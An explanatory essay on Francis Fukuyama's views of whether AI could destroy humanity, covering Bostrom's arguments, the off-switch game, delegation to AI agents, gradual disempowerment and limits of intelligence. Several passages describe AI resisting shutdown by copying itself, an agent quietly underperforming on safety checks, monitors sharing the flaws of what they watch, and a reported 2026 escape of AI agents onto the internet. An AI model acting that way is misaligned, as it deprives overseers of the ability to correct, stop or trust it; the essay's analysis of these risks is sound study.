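# Francis Fukuyama on the risk that AI could destroy humanity

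## The extinction arguments and Fukuyama's early doubts

Francis Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University. He became famous for "The End of History?", a 1989 essay that he expanded into a 1992 book. In it he argued that liberal democracy satisfies human nature better than any rival system and so may be the end point of political development. Most of his later work deals with states, bureaucracies, trust and identity. For years he thought the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity belonged to science fiction. In June 2025 he called the threat real, and in September 2026 he wrote that he had become more open to some of the scenarios described by people he calls "doomers". Researchers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

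In an early 2025 interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama said he had always held that technology in general drives history, so history cannot end unless technological development does. Heavy industry concentrated power in the nineteenth century, while the internet spread it out, in his view so thoroughly that it wrecked the shared facts democracies need.

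But he feared biotechnology most. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that human rights rest on human nature, so anyone who can make heritable changes to that nature can also unsettle those rights. At the time he called the information technology revolution "benign", according to the introduction to *My Q&A with Francis Fukuyama on AI and liberal democracy*. He conceded to Walker that the internet had turned out far more disruptive than he had imagined, but still thought the challenge from biotechnology "more fundamental". Both worries concern what people do to each other and to themselves with new tools. Other writers raised the separate worry that a tool could itself act against everybody.

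### How the argument runs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts from the premise that machines may become more intelligent than humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the general cognitive abilities of a human, and a superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no obvious reason why the human brain should be the upper limit of intelligence, and a machine that is good at AI research could help build its own successor. Fukuyama has never said whether he accepts this premise. In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he wrote that he was in no position to judge whether AGI or superintelligence is even possible, and then granted AGI for the sake of argument.

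The next claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill does not settle what the ends should be. A superintelligence could devote itself to working out the decimal places of pi. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect bad goals. It does undermine one reason many people have for expecting good goals, which is that a very intelligent machine would notice that a cruel or pointless goal is not worth having.

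Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals give an agent the same few intermediate goals. The machine that calculates pi would produce more digits if it had more computers, and would stop producing them if someone switched it off or changed its goal. So it has a reason to gain resources, stay switched on and protect its goal from editing, although nobody gave it these aims and it need not fear death or hate anyone. People use land, energy and materials that would serve the machine's goal, and they might interfere with it, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal could destroy us as a side effect.

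Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and writer on AI, thinks it is a mistake to talk about machines having goals at all. Replying to Fukuyama's June 2025 essay in the comments at Persuasion, the magazine that carries Fukuyama's column, he wrote that AI systems don't "want" anything and cannot go rogue in the ordinary sense of the word. This objection to Bostrom is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's argument needs only a system that reliably picks actions leading to some result. A chess program feels no desire, but it still defends its king because moves that lose the king do not lead to wins. Kaplan's point is better taken as a fair doubt about whether trained AI systems will pick actions this way consistently, over long stretches and in unfamiliar situations.

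The psychologist Steven Pinker has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the gap between intelligence and goals. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being smart is different from wanting something, so there is no reason to expect a smart machine to seek power unless someone builds that in. Bostrom's answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine can come to seek power without being built to, because power helps with almost any goal. The blogger Scott Alexander criticized Pinker in October 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

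Bostrom's theses show at most that disaster could happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the early 2000s, argues that we should expect it. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, he wrote that if someone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen". He and Nate Soares argued the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) gives the book's subtitle as "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All".

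They argue, roughly, that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Good behaviour in training is compatible with many different inner goals. Similarly, our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar because it carried energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. In their view, few of the goals a system might end up with would allow humanity to survive, and a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it and try again.

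This claim is much stronger than Bostrom's and needs a stronger argument. One can accept both theses and still think training will get AI close enough to what we want, or that failures will be early and small enough to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reviewing the book on his blog, was partly persuaded. He still suspected "practical bottlenecks" that Yudkowsky and Soares had not fully accounted for, but thought a reader who accepts even a quarter of what they write should want governments to be more cautious.

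### Two public statements in 2023

The argument reached the general public in the spring of 2023 through two documents that people often confuse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. Their reasons included propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of our civilisation. Elon Musk signed the letter, but Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it understated the problem.

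The other document is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. The newsletter column *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* reproduces it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement does not call for a pause or any other measure, which made it possible for people building the most advanced systems to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both did, though neither had signed the pause letter. That letter also covered a mix of worries, whereas the statement covers only extinction.

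Critics answered on the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Fukuyama's position was close to this. On 17 April, between the two statements, he had published *AI, Technology, and Equality* (2023) in the magazine American Purpose, about whether AI would destroy more jobs than it creates or turn out to be a great equaliser.

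### The 2023 interview

His fullest discussion of AI from that year is a conversation with Mathilde Fasting of Civita, a Norwegian think tank. American Purpose republished an excerpt on 1 August 2023 as *Democracy and the AI Revolution*. In it Fukuyama mentions Photoshop's generative fill, which Adobe released in late May, so the conversation probably took place around the time of the extinction statement or later.

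An audience member asked whether AI would speed up democratic decline, and Fukuyama named two clear challenges. The first was the loss of certainty about information. Deepfakes, fabricated images and video that look real, make it hard to trust anything online, and he expected the distrust to spread to institutions in general, including courts that rely on photographic evidence. The second was manipulation. Social media companies already target people with advertising, and AI could make the targeting change automatically once people notice it. He also discussed China's use of machine learning to monitor individuals, but pointed out that people there had still protested against the zero-Covid rules. He preferred technology that certifies where a digital file came from to a ban, and thought that using technology to counter the ill effects of technology might often be the best we can do.

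In the interview, Fukuyama does not mention extinction, a machine that escapes control, or either of the spring's statements. Fasting did not ask about them, so the omission is weak evidence of what Fukuyama thought. Claims that he publicly ridiculed the risk in 2023 lack a primary source. The dangers that came to his mind first all involved people using AI on other people.

Fukuyama told Fasting that biotechnology might still prove more consequential than AI, because it gives some people tools to control the behaviour of others, which twentieth-century propaganda and police states had failed to do in the long run. It is also harder to police than nuclear technology. Inspectors and satellites can watch a nuclear programme because it needs large industrial plants, but a gene-editing laboratory fits inside a shipping container. He passed on a colleague's account of a researcher who had built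 a new variant of monkeypox from a genetic code downloaded from the internet. He could readily imagine a catastrophe from a technology that nobody can monitor, but he had biology in mind rather than AI. The obstacle he saw to controlling AI was rivalry. If Europe or the United States holds back, China may pull ahead, and without a global scheme of regulation everyone is stuck in the competition.

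Fukuyama's doubts rest on his view that technology runs ahead and societies catch up after a lag. His examples are printing, which helped bring on 150 years of religious war before people reconciled themselves to it, and radio, which served dictators before governments learned to regulate it. The pattern is real, but it holds for technologies that left survivors who could learn from them. Yudkowsky claims that superintelligence would leave none, and if he is right, past recoveries are no comfort. If AI does its damage bit by bit, Fukuyama's precedents are the better guide.

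### Whom he has answered by name

Fukuyama is not known to have replied by name to Yudkowsky, to Bostrom, or to any signatory of either statement about having signed it. He mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom in the Fasting interview, the Walker interview or *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. Some signatories do appear in these sources, but for other reasons. In the essay, Fukuyama lists Altman and Hassabis among Silicon Valley's new "icons of brilliance" and does not mention that both had signed a warning about extinction. Musk comes up in the Walker interview as one of several billionaires drifting towards the belief that the cleverest should rule.

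Fukuyama's closest connection to the book is indirect. Yascha Mounk, who founded Persuasion, interviewed Soares about it, but Fukuyama took no part. It would therefore be wrong to say that he refuted the extinction argument or was converted by it. With Walker he spent more time on whether a machine could be conscious, and complained that computer scientists such as Marvin Minsky simply assumed it would be. Consciousness matters to whether machines deserve rights, but not to Bostrom's argument, which applies equally to a machine that feels nothing.

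### The off switch

He did have one direct objection to the argument. In his essay *Delegation and Destruction* (June 2025), he recalled that he had never understood why people could not simply press the "off" switch on a machine that was running wild. He was giving up this objection by then, but many people share it, and it deserves careful consideration. AI systems run on chips in buildings that somebody owns, and they need a great deal of electricity, which people can cut off.

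The standard reply comes from instrumental convergence. A system capable enough to be dangerous is also capable enough to know about the switch, and being switched off would keep it from achieving nearly any goal. It would therefore have a reason to behave well while the switch still works and meanwhile copy itself to other machines or persuade the people in charge to leave it running, so that pressing the switch would no longer help by the time anyone wanted to.

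How good the reply is depends heavily on the machine's goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley imagined a machine that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Let U be the value of its plan to the person. The machine can act at once, which is worth the average of U, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or let the person decide. A person who judges correctly will stop the plan whenever U is negative, so letting her decide is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either alternative.

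In one example, the machine gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and letting her switch the machine off if the plan is bad is worth 6. If the machine is instead 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, but deferring drops to about 9.4 if she judges wrongly one time in twenty. A confident machine facing a fallible person therefore does better, by its own estimate, if it bypasses the switch. This assumes that the machine's goal is to satisfy her preferences. Her decision would give no useful information to a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi, so that machine would have no reason to defer.

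So resistance to the switch is not inevitable, and designers may be able to build machines that accept it. But having a switch does not settle the matter by itself. The reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that a clever machine could evade people who control the buildings and the power supply. Fukuyama later strongly challenged the broader assumption that intelligence by itself brings power.

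Events have tested both sides' arguments a little. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe AI agents that escaped control inside OpenAI in May 2026 and got onto the internet, where successive groups started, ended and started again over the summer. No AI permanently avoided being shut off, but an off switch is of little use to people who haven't noticed that there is something to turn off.

An article from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD) points out that private investment in AI came to $92 billion in 2022, and that companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models while universities produced three. It comments, "Good luck turning all that off." One operator can stop one system, but stopping a whole industry takes agreement among rivals, each of whom loses by going first. Fukuyama had described this problem to Fasting in 2023 without connecting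 it to the off switch. He changed his mind in June 2025 over another problem of human behavior, that people might hand so much authority to machines that they could no longer take it back.

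## Losing control by handing over authority

Fukuyama studied delegation, which means giving another person or a machine the authority to decide on one's behalf, long before he worried about AI. In the late 1990s, when Silicon Valley was praising flat organisations without bosses, he and Abe Shulsky, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, toured US Army bases to find out whether the army could learn from such organisations. He told Walker that the army already understood delegation. After Vietnam it had borrowed a German doctrine called *Auftragstaktik*, under which generals give only broad direction and leave as much as possible to the lowest level of command. *Delegation and Destruction* applies this thinking to machines.

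### Why organisations have to delegate

Fukuyama starts from the claim that no large organisation can work without delegation, because people at the bottom know things that people at the top don't. In his military example, a second lieutenant attacking a village can see what is happening there better than a general a hundred kilometres back, who can't see it at all. At Toyota, any worker who spotted a defect could pull a cord and stop the whole assembly line. He takes the general point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that most useful economic information is local, so local buyers and sellers will set prices better than a central planner.

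The lieutenant may not do what the general wants. He may be frightened, lazy, or keen on a medal, and the general sees only his report. Economists call this the principal-agent problem: it is hard to make a delegate (the agent) do what the one who delegates (the principal) wants when the principal cannot see everything the agent does. If the general insists on approving every move by radio, the lieutenant obeys, but the chance to take the village has gone by the time the general answers. Leaving the lieutenant alone lets him act quickly and use his local knowledge, but the general must then accept whatever he does. Readers commenting at Persuasion quoted Fukuyama on this tradeoff: "There is no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control".

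How much authority to delegate depends on who receives it. Fukuyama told Walker that the Federal Reserve can leave a lot to its staff of PhD economists, while airport screeners need simple rules. In his 2013 article "What Is Governance?" he drew the relation between autonomy and quality of government as an upside-down U. Government improves as officials get more autonomy, then gets worse when they have too much. More capable officials can use more autonomy before that happens. He was still working on the problem in April 2025, when he gave the Stanford seminar described in CDDRL's *Rethinking Bureaucracy*.

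Fukuyama usually favours delegating more authority. He told Walker that most dysfunctional organisations delegate too little, and that Elon Musk's cost-cutting project DOGE had it "180 degrees wrong" in thinking American officials had too much freedom. His warning about machines is therefore rather surprising, because if capability were all that mattered, a machine with more knowledge than any official should get more authority than any official has had.

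### An AI agent in the lieutenant's place

A delegate needs loyalty as well as capability, however. One reader quoted the essay's description of a good delegate as "a subordinate whose judgment and loyalty you trust". A delegate with good judgment but little loyalty is worse than a fool, because he is more effective at pursuing aims other than the job he was given.

Suppose the general replaces the lieutenant with agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions itself. The general knew a good deal about the lieutenant without watching him. The lieutenant trained in the army's schools, wants to stay alive, would like a promotion and fears a court martial. His sergeant might also refuse an insane order or report it. Little of this applies to the AI, which has no career to lose. A second copy of the same model, assigned to monitor the first, may have the same flaws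 and miss the first one's errors. The AI can also take thousands of actions before anyone reads a report.

Fukuyama himself distrusts these systems because of how companies make them. In a conversation released on 25 June 2025, Mounk's *Francis Fukuyama on War in the Middle East*, he said that nobody programs the most advanced ones. He said they are "growing" by taking in knowledge, trying things and doing more of what works, so someone who delegates to one can't know whether to trust it. He also said that the machines themselves control this process, which goes too far, since companies choose the data and decide which behaviour scores well. But he is right that nobody writes the resulting behaviour down in advance or can yet reliably work it out by inspecting the finished system, and his argument depends on that point.

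A delegate like this could do poor work for a long time before anyone noticed. Suppose an AI agent put less effort into one kind of task, such as safety checks that delay a product, and never mentioned it. Its employer would see mediocre results and might well blame the difficulty of the work. To detect the reduced effort, the employer would have to compare the agent's results on those tasks with its results on equally hard tasks of another kind, and few would do this.

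### Why people would hand over too much

Fukuyama thinks people will delegate to machines they can't trust. This doesn't follow from the argument above, since a sensible manager would stop at the right point on the curve, but he doesn't expect us to stop there. The subtitle of the July 2025 podcast episode he made from the essay, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, contains the prediction that we will "delegate too much authority to machines".

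Fukuyama expects people to delegate more authority to AI agents, mainly for the same reason they delegate it to lieutenants. Authority goes to whoever has the knowledge and can act quickly, and he expects AI agents to become increasingly knowledgeable and fast. His other reason is competition. He told Mounk that China and the United States are racing towards AGI, that companies are racing too, and that any limit on delegation slows down whoever adopts it.

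Careful people can end up delegating too much to AI. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion gains $10 million a year by letting AI agents act without human review, and this adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $100 million a year, ten times the gain. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year. It therefore has a financial reason to go ahead, and if it holds back, a rival may take its customers.

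Fukuyama's example of this pressure comes from war. He told Mounk that people had long promised to keep a human in the loop before a machine could kill, but that drones in Ukraine were already picking and destroying targets on their own. This overstates the situation in mid-2025. People still piloted most of the drones on both sides, and autonomy usually took over only for the final approach, after an operator had chosen the target. But the reason armies wanted even this limited autonomy supports his point. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, so an army that insists on human control until the last second will miss more often.

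He also told Walker that nobody wants to give up power, which seems to count against his prediction. He asked how people would react if a computer advised them to hand power to smart machines. They would probably react badly, but they may never face the question in that form. Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), points out that each decision to delegate can make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. People might go on choosing, but only among options that an AI had narrowed down, without learning what it left out. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision one AI handles. A falling override rate would be hard to interpret, though, because it would also fall if the recommendations were getting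 better.

Some people expect humans to hand over control to AI deliberately. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that most AI companies know that letting AIs take charge is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

Fukuyama's remarks to Mounk a year later, in the summer of 2026, suggest one reason why people might find it hard to take the authority back. He said he had forgotten much of the programming he once knew because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now did it for him. He worried about a generation unable to do anything without AI, much as young people who grew up with GPS can't read a map. He was talking about personal independence and didn't connect this to extinction, but his worry strengthens the June argument, because an organisation can dismiss a bad delegate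 only if somebody else can still do the work.

Managers can reasonably reply that they have dealt with delegation for a very long time. One reader of the essay, a chief executive, wrote that balancing delegated authority against rules is "the entire enchilada" of running a company. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, on spinellis.gr, extends the point to AI agents, arguing that delegating to one is neither wise nor reckless in itself and that much of the resistance looks like a moral panic.

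In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson ruined Barings, a London bank, by hiding losses of more than £800 million, which he could do because the bank let him both make trades and settle them. Giving the two jobs to different people was a cheap and well-known remedy. Similar controls should help a lot with AI agents too, but they require a checker who understands the work and doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Such checkers get scarcer as agents become more capable than their supervisors and firms use the same model to do the work and to check it. Other banks were also able to learn from Barings' failure, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that destroyed humanity.

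### Feelings, goals and authority

Walker published his interview on 31 July 2025, after the essay, but almost certainly recorded it earlier, because Fukuyama predicts in it that Donald Trump will drop Musk, and Trump and Musk fell out publicly in early June. RealClearBooks was linking to the essay by 16 June. So the interview probably records what Fukuyama thought shortly before he called the threat existential.

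Fukuyama called the Turing test "ridiculous". In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether an interrogator could tell them from people in a written conversation. Fukuyama took the test to mean that a machine that behaves like a human basically is one, which is more than Turing claimed. He objected that chatbots already behave that way without giving any sense of real emotion behind the words. He also said that Marvin Minsky's assumption that a computer on the scale of the brain will become conscious is one of the biggest unproven assumptions there is, since nobody knows where consciousness comes from.

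Fukuyama borrowed an example from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* to argue against people who infer feelings from behaviour. A robot with a heat sensor can pull its hand out of a flame without feeling pain. But the robot moves its hand whether or not it feels pain, so doubting that machines are conscious is no reason to worry less about what they might do.

He seems to have seen this. When Walker asked what politics would look like if millions of people believed that AIs were conscious, he declined to predict and said the big issue would be power, specifically whether people let machines make life-and-death decisions about other people. He suspected that "we probably will". He didn't describe this as a threat to the species, and when he explained his theory of delegation later in the interview, using armies, factories and DOGE as examples, he never mentioned AI. The June essay connected the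 theory to AI.

Fukuyama's argument therefore requires people to give machines authority, but it doesn't require machines to have feelings. It is less clear whether it requires them to have goals, since delegation can go wrong even when software has none. In August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because it had given faulty software authority to trade and nobody stopped it in time.

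But Fukuyama also told Mounk that an AI might copy itself into other computers before anyone decided to shut it off. Software doesn't usually do that by accident, so this scenario assumes an AI with goals, at least in the minimal sense that it reliably picks actions leading to some result. It also relies on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, although Fukuyama doesn't use the term.

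### Kaplan's objection

The comment signed by Jerry Kaplan, very likely the AI entrepreneur of that name, called the essay's claim of an existential threat "a wild exaggeration". His complaint that AI systems don't "want" anything is even weaker against Fukuyama than against Bostrom, because the Knight Capital software didn't want anything either. Kaplan agrees that AI can make mistakes with serious consequences, and that agents without proper limits could do a lot of damage.

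He sees AI as a tool and thinks the real danger comes from people who use it maliciously. Fukuyama worries about those people too, but this argument doesn't depend on them, because the general and the firm in the examples above lose control without meaning any harm.

One of Kaplan's two better points is that people won't be so careless. Agentic AI was "pretty much nowhere yet", he wrote, and only a fool would let it sign contracts or make arbitrary financial commitments. He expected organisations to take 10 to 20 years to absorb the technology, with plenty of time for testing. If he is right, the prediction that we will delegate too much is wrong. His description was fair to the products of mid-2025, but his timetable looks less reliable now. In an October 2026 interview with Lehmann, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't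 bite. He treated agents as another matter, and his real worries included cybersecurity and product liability. He still called the idea of AI rising up to wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense".

Fukuyama also wrote that even if he wanted to build an AI system to destroy humanity, he doubted that it would make any progress soon. A great deal can go wrong in a company or an army without killing everyone on Earth, and his argument is weakest in explaining how such failures could lead to human extinction.

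### From lost control to extinction

Fukuyama told Mounk that he could now see much more clearly how AI might wipe out the human race. AI agents might talk to each other in a language that only they understood, copies might survive an attempt to shut them down, and armies were already handing over the decision to kill. He called the result the loss of control problem. He recommended interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. He said Hinton was more credible than Sam Altman because Hinton's career was largely done, while Altman had a commercial interest in playing down the dangers.

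Fukuyama spoke of wiping out the human race, but he doesn't explain why losing control would lead to extinction rather than a long series of damaging accidents. One could argue that losing control permanently would be an existential risk even if everyone lived, since the term includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, but that wouldn't explain why humanity would die out.

In the standard story of a power-seeking machine, a system pursuing a goal that people obstruct has a reason to get them out of the way. Delegation would make this much easier, because a machine that already runs the power grid doesn't have to capture it. In that case Fukuyama has described how such a machine gets its opportunity. His own scenario requires much less of the machine, which doesn't have to outwit anyone to gain authority that people are giving away. The early signs of trouble are also different.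 Someone worried about delegation would test AI systems for deception, as they would if they feared a takeover, but would also want to know who in each organisation can still say no.

The other candidate is "gradual disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described in a paper of that name in January 2025. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. Rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers, companies needed workers and customers, and these people could strike, refuse or leave. If AI takes over this work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even where people can still vote. A state that draws its revenue from automated companies and keeps order with automated police can ignore its citizens with few consequences. Changes in the economy, the state and culture also reinforce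 each other, for example when economic power is used to buy political influence, until people can no longer secure what they need to live.

Kulveit's argument about gradual disempowerment resembles Fukuyama's in that nobody has to seize power and every step can look sensible. The important difference is that perfectly loyal AI agents would solve most of Fukuyama's problem, since he fears delegates who don't do what their principals want, but they wouldn't solve Kulveit's. Even if every company and ministry got exactly what it asked of its machines, most people could end up with no say, because none of those organisations needed them any more. Gradual disempowerment is therefore harder to fix by better engineering. It is also harder to test, since it is a forecast about whole societies with no earlier case to compare.

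Fukuyama is not known to have discussed the paper. He came close to its subject in the summer of 2026, when he told Mounk that AI would take the livelihoods of people who work at computers and enrich those at the top of the companies that build it, until the state might be unable to counterbalance them. In his version, power ends up with humans, the owners of those companies, and a strong enough government could break the companies up as the United States broke up Standard Oil. He wasn't sure that future governments would be strong enough.

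## Why he doubts that intelligence alone brings power

Four months after calling the threat from AI existential, Fukuyama published *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), an essay on how little intelligence can do by itself. It opens with a college friend, an investor who has always admired people he considers "very smart", meaning good at mathematics and rich because of it. Fukuyama thinks Silicon Valley shares this admiration and therefore expects too much from a machine smarter than people. He disputes the forecast that superintelligence will raise annual growth in advanced economies from 2 or 3 per cent to 10, 15 or even 20. The essay doesn't discuss extinction, but his doubts also bear on the argument that AI could cause it, which assumes that a machine smarter than people could achieve its goals in the physical world.

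Before he grants for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive, Fukuyama reports one reason to think it may never do so. The writer Erik Larson (Fukuyama spells it "Eric Larsen") argues that language models are good at sifting existing knowledge but can't do what the philosopher C. S. Peirce called abduction, which Larson considers necessary for true discovery. A doctor uses abduction when she sees an unfamiliar set of symptoms and guesses at a disease that would produce them.

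The view has aged badly. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (October 2026) reported in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". Mathematics isn't a complete test of abduction, because humans had posed the question and because a proof can be checked line by line, unlike a scientific hypothesis. Still, mathematicians had wanted a proof for 35 years, so the models couldn't have just looked it up in the literature.

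Fukuyama only reported Larson's view, and his own argument does not depend on it. Mathematics even fits that argument fairly well, because thought is almost the only input and proving a theorem does not require a permit, a supplier or a finance minister.

### One input among many

Fukuyama's central claim is that intelligence is not the binding constraint on economic growth. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of the others does not help. If a bakery's only oven is always full, hiring another baker will not produce more bread, however skilled the baker is. In the note to a November 2025 podcast on the same theme, Fukuyama called intelligence "only one of many inputs" that growth requires.

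Suppose a railway takes ten years, three for design and seven for land, permits and construction. A machine that produces the design instantly cuts this to seven years, but a machine a thousand times cleverer couldn't cut the design time any further. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones study the same problem for whole economies. They ask under what conditions AI could bring a massive rise in growth rates, or even growth without bound in a finite time. One of their answers, close to Fukuyama's, is that as automation makes some tasks cheap, growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and still hard to improve.

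His evidence that intelligence isn't scarce is weaker. He points out that humans collectively have more cognitive ability than ever before, but there could still be too little of it, just as a hospital can have more nurses than ever and still need more. He also mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but there the missing input seems to have been something very like intelligence. Greater intelligence might also loosen the other constraints. Fukuyama therefore needs to show that it won't, and he tries to do this for materials, manufacturing and politics.

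### Does twice the GDP need twice the stuff?

Fukuyama believes that the planet can't support 8 billion people at an American standard of living. He writes that at 10 per cent annual growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else.

Fukuyama compares growth rates of 2.5 and 10 per cent a year. At 2.5 per cent, output doubles in about 28 years. At 10 per cent, it doubles in about 7.3 years and grows more than fourteenfold in 28. If each doubling of output required twice as much land, water and copper, he would plainly be right.

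But GDP measures the value of what an economy produces, not its weight. A better drug can add a great deal to GDP and weigh no more than the drug it replaces. Fukuyama had made a similar point when Walker asked him, in *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, about a future without paid work. He predicted that a lot of activity would move into things we don't think of as material, because "you can only drive so many cars, eat so many chocolate cookies".

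The answer depends on how quickly material use per dollar of output falls. To hold total material use steady at 10 per cent growth, it would have to fall by about 9 per cent a year. Since 1970 the world economy has grown roughly fivefold and its use of raw materials more than threefold, so material use per dollar has fallen by less than 1 per cent a year. At that pace, an economy growing at 10 per cent would still double its material use about every eight years. Fukuyama's step from GDP to materials doesn't hold as he states it, but the historical record mostly supports his conclusion. The best reason to doubt that the historical ratio would hold is that growth this fast would probably consist largely of things nobody buys yet.

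Nothing like it has happened so far. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before (Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026), a rate at which it would take 33 years to double. Such ordinary growth is striking when AI can prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but it is what Fukuyama would expect. It isn't strong evidence for his view, though, because the forecasts he attacks were about superintelligence, and new technologies often take a long time to affect productivity figures. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they rebuilt their factories to make good use of them. Fukuyama himself told Walker that Thomas Edison could have foreseen almost none of the later uses of electricity.

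### Stuck bolts

His doubts about manufacturing come partly from his own workshop, where he has built furniture, computers and robots. Designers try something, watch it fail and change it. He writes that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave. In the summer of 2026 he gave Mounk the example of a mechanic with a stuck bolt. Too much force strips it and too little won't move it, so the mechanic goes by feel. Fukuyama calls this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that can't be fully written down. He said it is very hard to recreate once a country has sent its factories abroad. He added that designers also depend on good relations with suppliers who can adjust a part when asked.

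He thinks two decades of software have made people forget this. Google and Meta could grow so fast because they didn't have to build untested devices for each new product. Companies that make physical things reach diminishing returns much sooner, which is why Tesla's growth impresses him. He does expect "huge productivity gains" from AI, and refers readers to Jerry Kaplan's predictions about robotaxis.

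"Ever" is too strong, because a simulation can prevent many failed prototypes without being perfect. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and it checks its ageing warheads largely with computer models and laboratory experiments. Those models draw on more than 1,000 earlier explosions, though, so Fukuyama could cite this example too. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer trials than we do, could run many of them at once, and could pass on what one robot learned about bolts to every other robot. Some trials would still take as long as they do now, such as studies of whether patients survive for five years.

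### Water for a city

The best part of the essay is an example from politics. Fukuyama attended a presentation by an engineer from a leading AI firm, who suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. He returned to what seems to be the same talk in "What AI Hypists Miss", a March 2026 column whose opening John Naughton quoted in his blog entry *Friday 27 March, 2026*. There he identifies the firm as OpenAI and says he has spent a decade teaching cases on why South Asian cities such as Hyderabad and Dhaka struggle to supply water. He also addresses the obvious objection that these cities are simply poor, writing that development institutions have been willing to fund water projects for years.

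If a superintelligence handed the mayor of such a city a perfect design for its water system, residents would still not want to pay higher bills. Unionised workers at the water authority would not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners would not want the streets torn up. The finance minister would have other priorities and be unable to raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, armed gangs that buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama allows that the superintelligence may understand these obstacles, but he thinks it will have "no way of overcoming" them.

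A good plan could overcome some of the opposition. Suppose the new system is worth $50 million a year to the city and costs the water workers $10 million a year in wages. The city could pay the workers $15 million a year and both would be better off, and a clever adviser might well find that deal. But the workers have to believe that the city will keep paying once the pipes are in the ground and it no longer needs their consent, and the next mayor may stop. The adviser can write a contract but can't make anyone trust the city to honour it, and the gangs are unlikely to be interested in a contract at all.

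Some cities do solve the problem. In 1993 the water utility in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, was losing 72 per cent of its water to leaks and theft. About fifteen years later it was losing around 6 per cent. Its director, Ek Sonn Chan, used ordinary methods, such as fitting meters and making powerful people pay. When an army general put a gun to his head, he came back with armed police and cut off the general's supply. Any water engineer could have told him what to do, but he also had courage and the government's support. A machine in his job would have needed somebody to give it authority over the police.

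### Political judgment

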